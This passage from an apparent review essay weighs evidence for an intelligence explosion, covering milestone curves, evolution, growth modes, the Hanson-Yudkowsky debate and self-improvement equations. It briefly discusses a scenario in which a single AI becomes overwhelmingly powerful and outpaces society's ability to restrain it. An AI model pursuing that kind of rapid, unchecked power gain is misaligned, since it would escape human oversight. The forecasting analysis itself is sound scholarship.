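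Panov extended the series into the distant past, as a hypothesis. The extended series implies that the chemistry leading up to life took five to seven billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. Other evidence suggests that it took less than 0.2 billion years on Earth. Panov proposed that the chemistry began on older planets and that life reached the Earth from space. A simpler explanation is that the pattern does not hold outside the period he fitted it to.

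Korotayev reads 2029 as a turning point, not as a date when anything becomes infinite. He expects the pace of change to slow for a long time afterward, and he thinks the slowdown has already started. His main precedent is world population, which left its hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the formula's end date. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* relies on the same precedent. Korotayev also quotes David LePoire, who studies these long trends too and attributes a slowdown to costlier energy, limited natural resources and fewer fundamental discoveries in the physical sciences. These arguments are about causes and don't come from the hyperbola itself, which has no slowdown before its end date.

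Starting from the internet in 1995, Korotayev's hyperbolic formula puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis's list has only one entry for those years. That fits Korotayev's view that the slowdown has begun, but it might also mean that Modis has become stricter about what counts as a milestone. A historian of AI could probably find a milestone for each of the four dates, though a sceptic could reject them all.

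If the hyperbolic trend is real, an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s would continue a pattern billions of years old, whereas steady exponential growth would fall below it.

### Memory bias

Modis himself raised the most serious doubt about milestone lists. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and the further back they look, the fewer events stand out. In 2012 Modis wrote that this alone could explain the exponential pattern of his milestones, and that there might be no large-scale acceleration at all.

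A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose someone picks one memorable event each time the distance to the present halves, so the list has events from four billion years ago, two billion, one billion, and so on down to a few decades ago. The person could do this even if notable events had happened at a constant rate. At a distance of *x* years, the gap to the next event is *x*/2, so the list shows 2/*x* events per year. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, and the end date is the day the person made the list.

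The real lists date from the early 2000s and give end dates in the late 2020s, a tiny gap on a scale of billions of years. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Korotayev computes the rate from the same dates he plots it against. Modis and Panov might then agree only because educated people around 2000 divided up the past in similar ways. Korotayev mentions that the American writer Henry Adams tried a similar calculation in 1909. One version put the singularity in 1921, just twelve years ahead, though another put it in 2025.

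Memory bias cannot explain all of the apparent acceleration. Population estimates do not depend on what people find memorable, and they followed a hyperbola for centuries. Fossils show that life remained microscopic for most of its history. Some of the acceleration is therefore real, but a list of milestones cannot show how much.

Modis has since answered his own objection by arguing that people are likely to remember the most important events, and that his forecasts rest mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for anyone to have forgotten one that important. This deals with forgetting, but people can also overrate what they have lived through. A historian in the year 3000 might treat the transistor, the internet and AI as a single computer revolution that began around 1949, rather than as three turning points. That revolution would have come 46 years after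 the previous milestone, and 77 years would already have passed without another.

### Five gaps and an unseen peak

Relying on the recent past also leaves very little data. Six milestones give only five gaps, which on Modis's list of major events are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years long. The bell-shaped curve has three adjustable numbers, for its height, its steepness and the position of its peak, so it will usually closely match what are in effect five data points.

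No gap between milestones on the list is longer than the one before it, so by Modis's measure the complexity added per milestone has never fallen. The fitted curve peaks between the internet and AI, just after the last measured value, so the forecast decline is entirely extrapolation. It is based on the gaps no longer shrinking as fast as they did between the Renaissance and the early twentieth century.

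The next milestone will decide a great deal, because its date fixes the value for AI.

| Date of the next milestone | Years after AI | Value for AI | Compared with the fitted 0.0363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 0.333 | 9.2 times |
| 2030 | 7 | 0.143 | 3.9 times |
| 2040 | 17 | 0.059 | 1.6 times |
| 2050 | 27 | 0.037 | about the same |
| 2100 | 77 | 0.013 | 0.4 times |

If Modis or anyone else added a 2026 milestone to the list, AI's value would be nine times what the curve predicts, and the peak would no longer be where Modis puts it. Because one person's judgement about one year can overturn the result, the method can't settle whether progress is about to speed up or slow down.

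The horizontal axis adds to the problem. Modis uses each milestone's number on the list instead of its date, because recent events are so crowded that no logistic curve in ordinary years could fit them. But milestone numbers don't correspond to any natural measure of time, and adding or removing an event shifts all the later ones. The axis also leads to odd conclusions. In 2012 Modis used the symmetry of his curve to infer that the Universe would end in roughly another 15 billion years.

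The assumption of equal importance is no better supported. In the list of 28, the first orangutans count as much as the invention of agriculture or the origin of life on Earth. The list makes sense only as a history of the steps that led to modern humans, as seen by modern humans. Modis has tried to make the selection less subjective by consulting several Nobel laureates. For the 2025 paper, he also took 25 of the 128 entries from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them himself. These entries add little independent evidence, because ChatGPT was trained on human writing, including similar lists.

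### The general case for S-curves

Modis also argues, without relying on milestones, that natural growth is never exponential for long and that every apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In logistic growth, which follows such a curve, the speed depends on the growth so far multiplied by the room left. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows slowly while there are few rabbits, and slowly again when little grass is left. Early on, the room left hardly changes, so the population grows by an almost constant percentage, as in exponential growth.

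This is why the two kinds of curve look alike at first. When growth has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). The difference is 11% at 10% of the ceiling and 15% at 13%, and halfway up the exponential is twice as high. Modis considers the curves impossible to confuse once they differ by 15%. With real data, telling them apart can take longer because a forecaster can keep adjusting the exponential to fit. Modis shows that an exponential described total US oil production as well as an S-curve did until 1951, when the S-curve had reached about 20% of its ceiling.

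Modis is right that growth in a finite world must level off, but this gives little indication of when. His own population estimates vary widely. When he fits an S-curve to twentieth-century figures, the population levels off within this century at around ten billion people or fewer. Using figures since the time of Christ instead, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He gives the higher ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75%, but even its low end is dozens of times the first ceiling.

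Two of his 2012 forecasts have since failed because they set the ceiling too low. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of the population to 33% within ten years and then pause. More than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. The largest processors then had a few billion transistors, and some now have more than a hundred billion. He had set the date of this ceiling in advance rather than finding the ceiling in the data, partly because Gordon Moore himself expected the trend to end.

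Kurzweil replies, in a response printed with Modis's chapter, that both forecasts track the wrong quantities. He argues that the number of people who do anything is bound to level off, and that the number of transistors on a chip reflects only one technology. He prefers calculations per second per dollar, which kept growing as new kinds of hardware replaced those that had levelled off.

Modis answers that a chain of S-curves usually lies inside a larger one. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a final limit to computing, but he calculated that computing could still improve at least a trillionfold. Both therefore expect an S-curve but disagree about its height, which nobody can work out from the shape alone.

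Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. This seems right, because superhuman AI could cause a break before the curve flattens, but only if the curve reaches that level first.

### Does society rein in runaway trends?

Modis also argues that societies restrain dangerous growth, often without anyone planning it. Deaths from car accidents in the United States levelled off in the mid-1920s at about 24 a year per 100,000 people and stayed near that level for some sixty years, although the number of cars kept rising. When deaths rose above this level in the late 1960s, a public outcry led to compulsory seat belts. Modis also predicted, from data up to 1988, that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths. Many people at the time feared far worse,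 but the figures for the following years matched his forecast.

The AIDS forecast was a success, and people would probably try to restrain an AI that was visibly doing harm. But in cases like AIDS, the public had years to notice the danger, argue about it and change its behaviour. An AI that improved fast enough could leave people too little time. Anyone who assumes that society will react quickly enough is therefore assuming that there will be no very fast explosion, which is the point in dispute.

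### Complexity as the rate at which entropy grows

In his more recent papers, Modis tries to give the bell-shaped curve a basis in physics. He uses *entropy* to mean the information needed to specify everything about a system, including its random details. When cream lies on top of black coffee, entropy is low and the cup is easy to describe. Once they have mixed completely, entropy is at its highest, but the cup is still easy to describe because it is the same everywhere. The cup is hardest to describe halfway through, when cream swirls through the coffee. Modis concludes that complexity behaves like the rate at which entropy grows, or *C* = d*S*/d*t*. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must rise to a peak and then fall.

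As a general definition, this would give a sealed library almost no complexity, because its entropy hardly changes, although its books contain as much as ever. Modis accepts that the formula breaks down for systems in equilibrium and offers it as a qualitative guide. Unlike the coffee cup, which is a closed system, the Earth constantly receives sunlight and gives off heat, so it can go on building organised structures for as long as the Sun shines, which Modis puts at about another five billion years. Even if the solar system is near the midpoint of its complexity, a curve spanning ten billion years cannot show what will happen by 2050.

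Modis's prediction of a decline also relies on a change in what "complexity" means. In his formula, the complexity that a milestone adds is 1 divided by the gap. If those additions get smaller, the total still increases, but more slowly. Modis concludes that complexity will fall because he treats the additions as complexity itself and their sum as something like entropy. If complexity instead means the information needed to describe organised structure, the same curve implies that it will level off.

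### What the curves leave out

Modis finds it plausible that slower population growth leads to slower innovation, which would explain the peak in his complexity curve. The yearly increase in world population was largest in 1997, and the curve peaks about 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. Modis does not claim that this proves the link.

If he is right, a shortage of new people bends the curve, and self-improving AI would remove that constraint, because software does not take years to grow up. If LePoire is right, and the cause is costly energy or a dwindling supply of fundamental discoveries, AI systems doing research would face the same limit as human researchers. The milestones would look the same in both cases. The 0.0363 that Modis calculates for AI and the 2029 in Korotayev's formula contain no information about the cause, so they cannot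 show whether what limited people would also limit a machine that redesigns itself.

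## Earlier changes in what drives growth

A curve fitted to past dates cannot show whether a new kind of improver would change the pace, but new kinds of improver have appeared before. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) agree that the first came with the origin of life. Until then, nothing built on its own successes. A star that burned for an unusually long time did not pass its structure on to other stars. Yudkowsky imagines a molecule that could copy itself but had only one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of forming. Once there were ten billion copies, it would be ten billion times easier to find. More importantly, some copies contained errors, and a few of these reproduced better than the original, which began a search that kept its improvements.

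He argues that nobody could have predicted squirrels by extending the trends of the previous nine billion years. He suspects he would have missed them too, and that on seeing the first replicator he might have expected it to fill its tidal pool and stop. So a very long trend can fail completely when a new process takes over. But nothing was searching before life began, whereas AI would take over from people, who already search rather well, so the later changes are closer comparisons.

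### What holds natural selection back

Natural selection finds new designs by altering designs that already work. *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi, 2008) explains why this both helps and hinders it. Very few possible arrangements of parts do anything useful, but the useful ones tend to resemble one another. Randomly changing a working clock is much more likely to produce another working clock than throwing gears together. Selection also preserves good designs after the individuals that carried them have died.

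A species cannot evolve a better design if every route to it leads through animals that cope worse than their parents. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate stages are of little use. An engineer, by contrast, can picture the whole wheel and axle before making either.

Selection also has to build complicated machinery in sequence because it lacks foresight. If gene B helps only animals that have gene A, B brings no advantage until A is common, and a gene C that needs both brings none until both are common. Many unrelated improvements can still spread at once, but most helpful mutations die out early. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproduction by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the species, because the few animals that first carry it may die before they breed. Each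 round of selection also takes a generation.

### Does selection favour complexity?

If selection steadily pushed life towards greater complexity, these limits would explain why the increase took so long. Biologists agree that the maximum complexity of organisms has risen, but *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes several competing explanations, with no consensus on which is right. In a *driven* trend, most lineages tend to become more complex. In a *passive* trend, lineages become simpler about as readily as they become more complex. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity, and the maximum rose without any general push.

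Miconi argues that the overall trend in complexity is passive. Most life is still bacteria, and many lineages have become simpler. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, and dust mites have lost their stomachs. In dogs and in Tasmanian devils, cancer cells have turned into single-celled parasites that spread from one animal to another. Miconi accepts that selection has driven particular lineages towards greater complexity, including the one that led to humans.

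The simplest kind of passive trend also slows down. If a lineage's complexity moves up or down at random in steps of fixed size, its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of time, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. Any real acceleration in the history of life must have had some other cause, such as bigger steps or a sustained bias toward greater complexity in particular lineages.

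Nobody can rerun the history of life, and *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity of the mammalian vertebral column* notes that few tests exist in real organisms. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) used a simulated ecosystem called Polyworld. Its creatures see, move, eat, fight and mate under the control of small neural networks, whose wiring they inherit with mutations. The starting population was too simple to survive unless it evolved.

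The researchers ran the simulation ten times, for about 400 generations each, and then repeated every run with selection switched off. Whenever a creature had died in the original run, the program killed one at random in the repeat, and whenever two had bred, it mated a random pair. Births and deaths therefore matched the original run exactly, but a creature's behaviour no longer affected its chances of surviving or breeding. The researchers measured complexity from the activity in each creature's brain, which scored high when different parts did different jobs but still shared information.

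For roughly the first 4,000 of the 30,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it. It then levelled off in most runs with selection, because the creatures had become good enough at living in their world and most further changes were harmful. In the runs without selection, complexity kept drifting upwards, caught up at about step 7,000 and ended higher, at around 0.33 compared with 0.275. In three of the ten runs with selection, a better way of life seems to have emerged late in the run, and complexity jumped again.

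*How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) also describes breeding the creatures for complexity itself. The complexity of their brains reached about 0.9, but most of them began spinning in tight circles and ignoring food. Spinning gave them a stream of varied but related images, which probably raised the score.

Even the random runs eventually levelled off because Polyworld is very simple and its genomes have a fixed length. Greater complexity may be useful in richer surroundings. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, for example, virtual organisms selected for their ability to move across icy terrain evolved more complex bodies. Still, the experiments show that a search process adds complexity only while it is useful. A self-improving AI might likewise become far more capable without making everything it designs more complex.

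Miconi gives three conditions for a sustained rise in complexity. Successful designs of ever greater complexity must exist, and the search method must not limit complexity. At every stage, the search must also have more ways to reach successful designs of equal or greater complexity than to reach designs that would make their own parents fail. A single simple but very efficient competitor could break the third condition. By 2008, computer simulations of evolution had produced nothing like nature's long rise in complexity, so the conditions are evidently hard to meet. Foresight would help an AI get past a region of failed designs to better ones, but only if better ones existed.

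### More intelligence from less new information

Evolution may even have slowed down while organisms were becoming more intelligent. Phil Goetz argues this in the LessWrong essay *Information theory and FOOM*. He measures new genetic information by counting protein domains, the modules from which cells build proteins. About 64% of known domains are more than two billion years old. By this measure, most new genetic information arose before there were any animals. Evolution then slowed, partly because large organisms live longer and give selection fewer chances to act.

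Intelligence came almost entirely after the slowdown. Goetz concludes that each addition to genetic information yielded more intelligence than the last. He estimates that half of the information in human DNA would build a bacterium at best, while 95–99% of it would build a chimpanzee. The trend in science seems to be the opposite, with each important discovery taking more papers and money than the last. He suggests that an AI might draw conclusions from existing knowledge as efficiently as evolution produced intelligence from genetic information, in which case people have found only a tiny part of what their data imply.

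Goetz admits that this last analogy is weak and calls several of his assumptions irresponsible. The measure is also doubtful because it counts the parts and largely ignores their arrangement. One reader objected that shuffling the pieces of a program would break it without changing the amount of code. If complexity means the information needed to describe organised structure, the arrangement counts too, and evolution may not have slowed. Still, Goetz's observation suggests that a slower search can produce faster progress when it has a large stock of working parts. This weakens the claim that the optimiser's limits determined the pace of historical progress.

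### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky uses human evolution, the best-known case of selection improving a mind, to argue that the returns on better brains are high. By his dates, the ape-like *Australopithecus* led to *Homo erectus* in 3.2 million years, and *Homo erectus* to modern humans in another 1.8 million. Because mutation and selection worked the same way throughout, the second stage should have taken far longer if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last. He admits that three names from the fossil record prove little by themselves, but adds that brain size also grew at a steady or slightly rising pace.

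Yudkowsky's second argument is that better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more worth having. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if better wiring had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, their brains should have shrunk. Instead, human brains became about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting after it becomes cheaper. Yudkowsky also points out that humans are far ahead of all their rivals. If later steps had been much harder than earlier ones, other apes should have had time to catch up.

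These arguments count against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough. They are weaker evidence about the returns on effort, because the effort may not have been constant. Selection on brains probably intensified once our ancestors competed mainly through their wits. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says the apparent acceleration could then reflect steady returns on growing effort. He adds that the returns cannot have fallen very far, because a mutation with only a tiny advantage is unlikely to spread.

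However, the advantage to the individual may have been larger than the gain in thinking. Miconi cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that the relative size of the neocortex in primates correlates with the size of their social groups, and not with their diet or range. If the main contest was against other members of the group, being slightly cleverer than a rival could have led to many more offspring. An AI trying to improve a training algorithm gets no such extra benefit from being slightly better. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that became intelligent can ask how hard it was, so it will find such a run of progress in its past even if these runs are extremely rare.

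A larger difficulty is that culture may explain most of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. Humans reached the Moon, but no single human could have done it. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans pass on what they learn. Learning to accumulate knowledge may have been a threshold that a species crosses only once. An AI built by people would already be past that threshold and could not gain by crossing it again.

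Yudkowsky replies that culture needs suitable brains, and that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly to each other. He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold for accumulating knowledge. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill to thousands of others. He points to the printing press, which seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing. However, he also considers the possibility that going from no accumulation to 1% accumulation would multiply a civilisation's output more than going from 1% to 99%.

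The printing press is his best example, but it supports the importance of culture at least as much as the importance of brains. Technology also kept accelerating while the design of the brain stayed the same. We cannot tell from fossils how much of the human advantage came from brains and how much from culture. For AI, though, the division may matter less than it seems, because software could both think better than humans and share what it learns better.

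### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson looks at how fast total output grows, regardless of what produces it. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he describes history as long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counts perhaps four, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The table gives his rounded doubling times for the three periods since humans appeared.

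| Growth mode | Began | Output doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 67 times |

Over a long time span, these steps look much like the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to milestones, but in Hanson's account the growth rate stays level for long periods and then jumps. A century of steady growth would therefore be evidence against the hyperbola, but it would fit Hanson's account as a period between two jumps.

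Hanson infers that another jump may come, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double. Applying the two speed-ups in the table to today's doubling time of 15 years gives a slightly longer range, about three to twelve weeks. He expects the change to take a few years at most. He also thinks it is perhaps overdue, because output had doubled about thirteen times under industry by 2008, compared with about eight times under foraging and ten under farming before the next mode began.

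He suggests *ems*, software copies of scanned human brains, as a cause. A company could add skilled workers almost at once by running ems on new computers, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could make the computers. This would break the trend without superhuman intelligence, since ems could be exactly as clever as the people they were copied from.

Yudkowsky thinks Hanson's estimate is too precise and probably too low. It considers only an increase in the number of minds, although the same computers could also run faster, larger or better-designed ones. He doubts that large numbers can make up for quality, because no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual work. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean he considers it negligible.

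### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to rise above its historical trend. They disagreed about whether earlier breaks in the trend were a good guide to the next, and whether one small project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

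Hanson's real example, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

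Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's mouse helped people to work but did not redesign the brains that would invent the next tool. He thinks the step to an optimiser that redesigns itself is comparable in size only to the origin of life, and that farming was too small a change to be a fair comparison.

Other critics replied that intelligence began improving itself long ago. Our ancestors chose clever mates, so brains helped to shape the next generation of brains. People also think with the help of writing, mathematics and machines, including the computers that help to design new chips. If these tools count as part of the thinker, it has been improving itself for thousands of years.

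Hanson argued that any new thing looks unprecedented under one description and familiar under another, just as a hammer resembles different objects depending on whether the aim is to drive nails or decorate a wall. He preferred economists' concepts for studying growth because they had already proved useful in many cases, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. Yudkowsky replied that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop cannot be used to predict what the loop will do.

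The reply is reasonable, but the historical record also undermines Yudkowsky's claim that only the origin of life offers a fair comparison. Farming raised growth rates 250-fold and industry raised them 67-fold with no comparable change in the human brain, so a trend can evidently break without the kind of loop he had in mind. This also makes an AI-driven break more plausible, since copying workers might be enough.

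Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about a narrower scenario, in which a single hand-written AI suddenly goes from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He noted that the first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but that the gains from farming and industry were shared more evenly, mainly because knowledge had become harder to keep secret. This is a good reason to expect the gains from AI to spread, but it does not show that growth would be slow.

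### Hall's self-improving society

J. Storrs Hall argues in *Foresight Institute's Singularity, part 3* (2009) that humanity as a whole looks recursively self-improving, because the scientific method, printing and the internet have all raised the rate at which people learn. He doesn't see this in individuals, since each person spends years relearning what others already know and adds very little.

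Hall then asks how fast one AI could improve itself if it were only as able as one researcher. He estimates that 30,000 people in the United States work in fields relevant to AI, and assumes that together they improve it at the pace of Moore's law. One researcher's share of that is about 0.002% a year. He argues that the AI would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware and software. It might get better at making chips, but Intel would too, so an AI that did everything itself would fall further and further behind the market.

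This is convincing for a single AI of human ability, but a company that owned one could make copies. Hall also considers a case in which all 30,000 researchers resign and use their salaries to rent computers for AIs that do their jobs. As computers get cheaper, the same money pays for more AIs, and as the AIs improve their own software, each of them does more. After ten years they do the work of about five billion people, which means that their research capacity doubles about every seven months.

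Hall calls this an upper bound and expects bottlenecks to keep the real rate lower. Calling it an upper bound seems too strong, because he assumes that software keeps improving at about the pace of Moore's law even though the workforce improving it grows more than 100,000-fold in his example. That assumption would be reasonable only if improvements became harder to find almost as fast as the workforce grew. He also argued that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have had drastically better tools. They did not have such tools in 2009, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

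### How far two jumps can be trusted

There are very few cases. Hanson lists about four breaks, but his doubling times for the human economy give only two jumps, and the earlier one depends on rough estimates of Stone Age populations. Yudkowsky recognises two fundamental breaks in the creation of complex order, the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, but gives no comparable measure of their size. Both lists also include only successes and omit projects like Engelbart's, which might have begun a new mode but did not, so they cannot show how often a promising new process changes the trend.

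These earlier changes do show that growth can be steady for a long time and still break from its trend, and that the break can be enormous. A forecaster in 1700 who knew the figures for foraging and farming might have expected growth to speed up 250-fold again, with the economy doubling every four years. The forecaster would have been right to expect a huge acceleration, but the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years, so the predicted growth would have been almost four times too fast. The forecaster also couldn't have inferred from the earlier jump that steam engines and factories would cause the next one.

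## Mathematical models of self-improvement

The history of farming and industry shows that growth can jump, but it contains no self-improving machine to measure. Researchers have therefore written equations for the feedback loop itself, and many start from this one:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *A* is the capability of an AI that improves itself, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which its capability rises, and the constant *k* sets the overall pace. The *growth exponent* *p* measures how strongly that speed depends on capability. Doubling the AI's capability doubles the speed if *p* is 1, quadruples it if *p* is 2, and leaves it unchanged if *p* is 0.

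Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2<sup>1−*p*</sup> times as long as the previous one. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | Between linear and exponential |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential |
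| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | Hyperbolic, infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | Just under 2 years | Hyperbolic, infinite after 2 years |

When *p* is below 1, capability still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When *p* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 has this effect, though the date can be very distant. An AI that starts out growing at a continuously compounded 100% a year would reach infinite capability after one year if *p* were 2, but only after a hundred years if *p* were 1.01. After ten years, the AI with *p* = 1.01 would be only 1.7 times as capable as one that had grown exponentially at the same initial rate.

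### When AI does the research

To find out what *p* might be, economists start from an equation for technological progress that Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The parameter *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and *β* is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so progress would be slower than exponential with a fixed number of researchers. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially because it allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow exponentially.

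If AI does the research, the number of researchers can grow much faster. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* a fixed amount of computing power. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

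Since *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup> is constant, this equation has the same form as the first, with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is larger than *β*. Economists often write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the *research returns*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, so *p* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies research output by 1.52, while new ideas become 1.32 times as hard to find, so the percentage growth rate rises by 15%. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 5.8 years, and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If the values of *λ* and *β* are swapped, *p* is 0.8. Difficulty then rises faster than research output, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 20 years. The next section covers the available estimates of *λ* and *β*.

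The same kind of feedback can explain why world population once grew hyperbolically. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in the first equation with *p* = 2. This feedback weakened when richer people chose to have fewer children. AI systems that do research, and that multiply whenever their software improves, would restore it.

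Economists have sometimes ruled out this kind of growth in advance. Sandberg cites a paper that rejects any model in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date or was zero at a finite date in the past. Only an exponent of exactly 1 avoids both. Sandberg objects that a model can describe a few decades well without holding for all time, and that nobody would reject Newton's theory of gravity because its formula gives an infinite force at zero distance.

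However, the equation with *L* = *CA* describes an explosion of efficiency, not intelligence, because its AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) discusses the AI researcher Toby Walsh's objection that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Walsh's example is that a dog that thought faster would presumably still not learn chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment. Walsh may well be right about dogs, but the equation assumes AI that can already do research as well as people, and many more such researchers would make more discoveries.

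### Solomonoff's infinity

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had modeled such a loop decades earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. Once AI systems did as much computer science as all human computer scientists, the research community would have doubled, and he expected the cost to halve every two years instead. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy more AI systems to do research, and their work would lower the cost further.

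In his equations, any positive rate of spending makes the research community infinitely large at a finite date. That date is 4.62 years away if a year's spending, at the initial price, buys as much AI research capacity as the whole human community has. It is 11.11 years away with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years away with a hundredth, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. The result depends much more on the assumption that twice as many researchers always halve the cost twice as fast, however far the technology has advanced. In Jones's terms, this assumption sets *λ* to 1 and *β* to 0.

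Solomonoff did not expect an infinite research community, but he thought a hundredfold increase within 11 years was very likely once the loop was under way. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. The weak point in his own equations, he wrote, was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling forever, because their fall had required a series of radically new technologies.

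*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simpler version of his model. As in Yudkowsky's example, the researchers run on the computers they improve, so successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and speed becomes infinite at year 4. A real laboratory would eventually face a delay that faster thinking cannot shorten. The table compares the old trend with the same loop if each doubling takes at least half a year.

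| Year | Old trend | Loop without a floor | Loop with a half-year floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 65,536 |

By year 6, speed in the loop with a floor has doubled eight times, compared with three times under the old trend. It is now 32 times what the old trend would have given, even though growth has been exponential again since year 3. A forecast based on the old trend is therefore badly wrong even in a model with no singularity. All three columns are the same at year 2, so the record up to that point would have contained no sign of the change.

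*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) models a gradual takeover of research by AI, yet computer speed visibly departs from its old trend only a few years before the singularity. People add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, and each addition multiplies computer speed by the same factor, which produces Moore's law. Computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their speed. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, speed is less than 1% above the old exponential trend 14 years before the singularity, 14% above it six years before, twice as high two years before, and 3.4 times as high one year before. A smooth record is therefore weak evidence against a coming break, although it is also what we would see if no break were coming.

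Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that every piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. His model still produced a singularity under weaker assumptions, such as speed rising with the square of knowledge, but it gave only exponential growth when speed rose in proportion to knowledge.

### Growth between exponential and hyperbolic

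Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models like these overstate how easily capability can reach infinity. In the equation with *p*, all growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, but Ord shows that this is because the equation raises *A* to a power. The speed of improvement could be any function *f*(*A*). Each small gain in capability takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed, so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level to infinity. There is a singularity only if this integral is finite.

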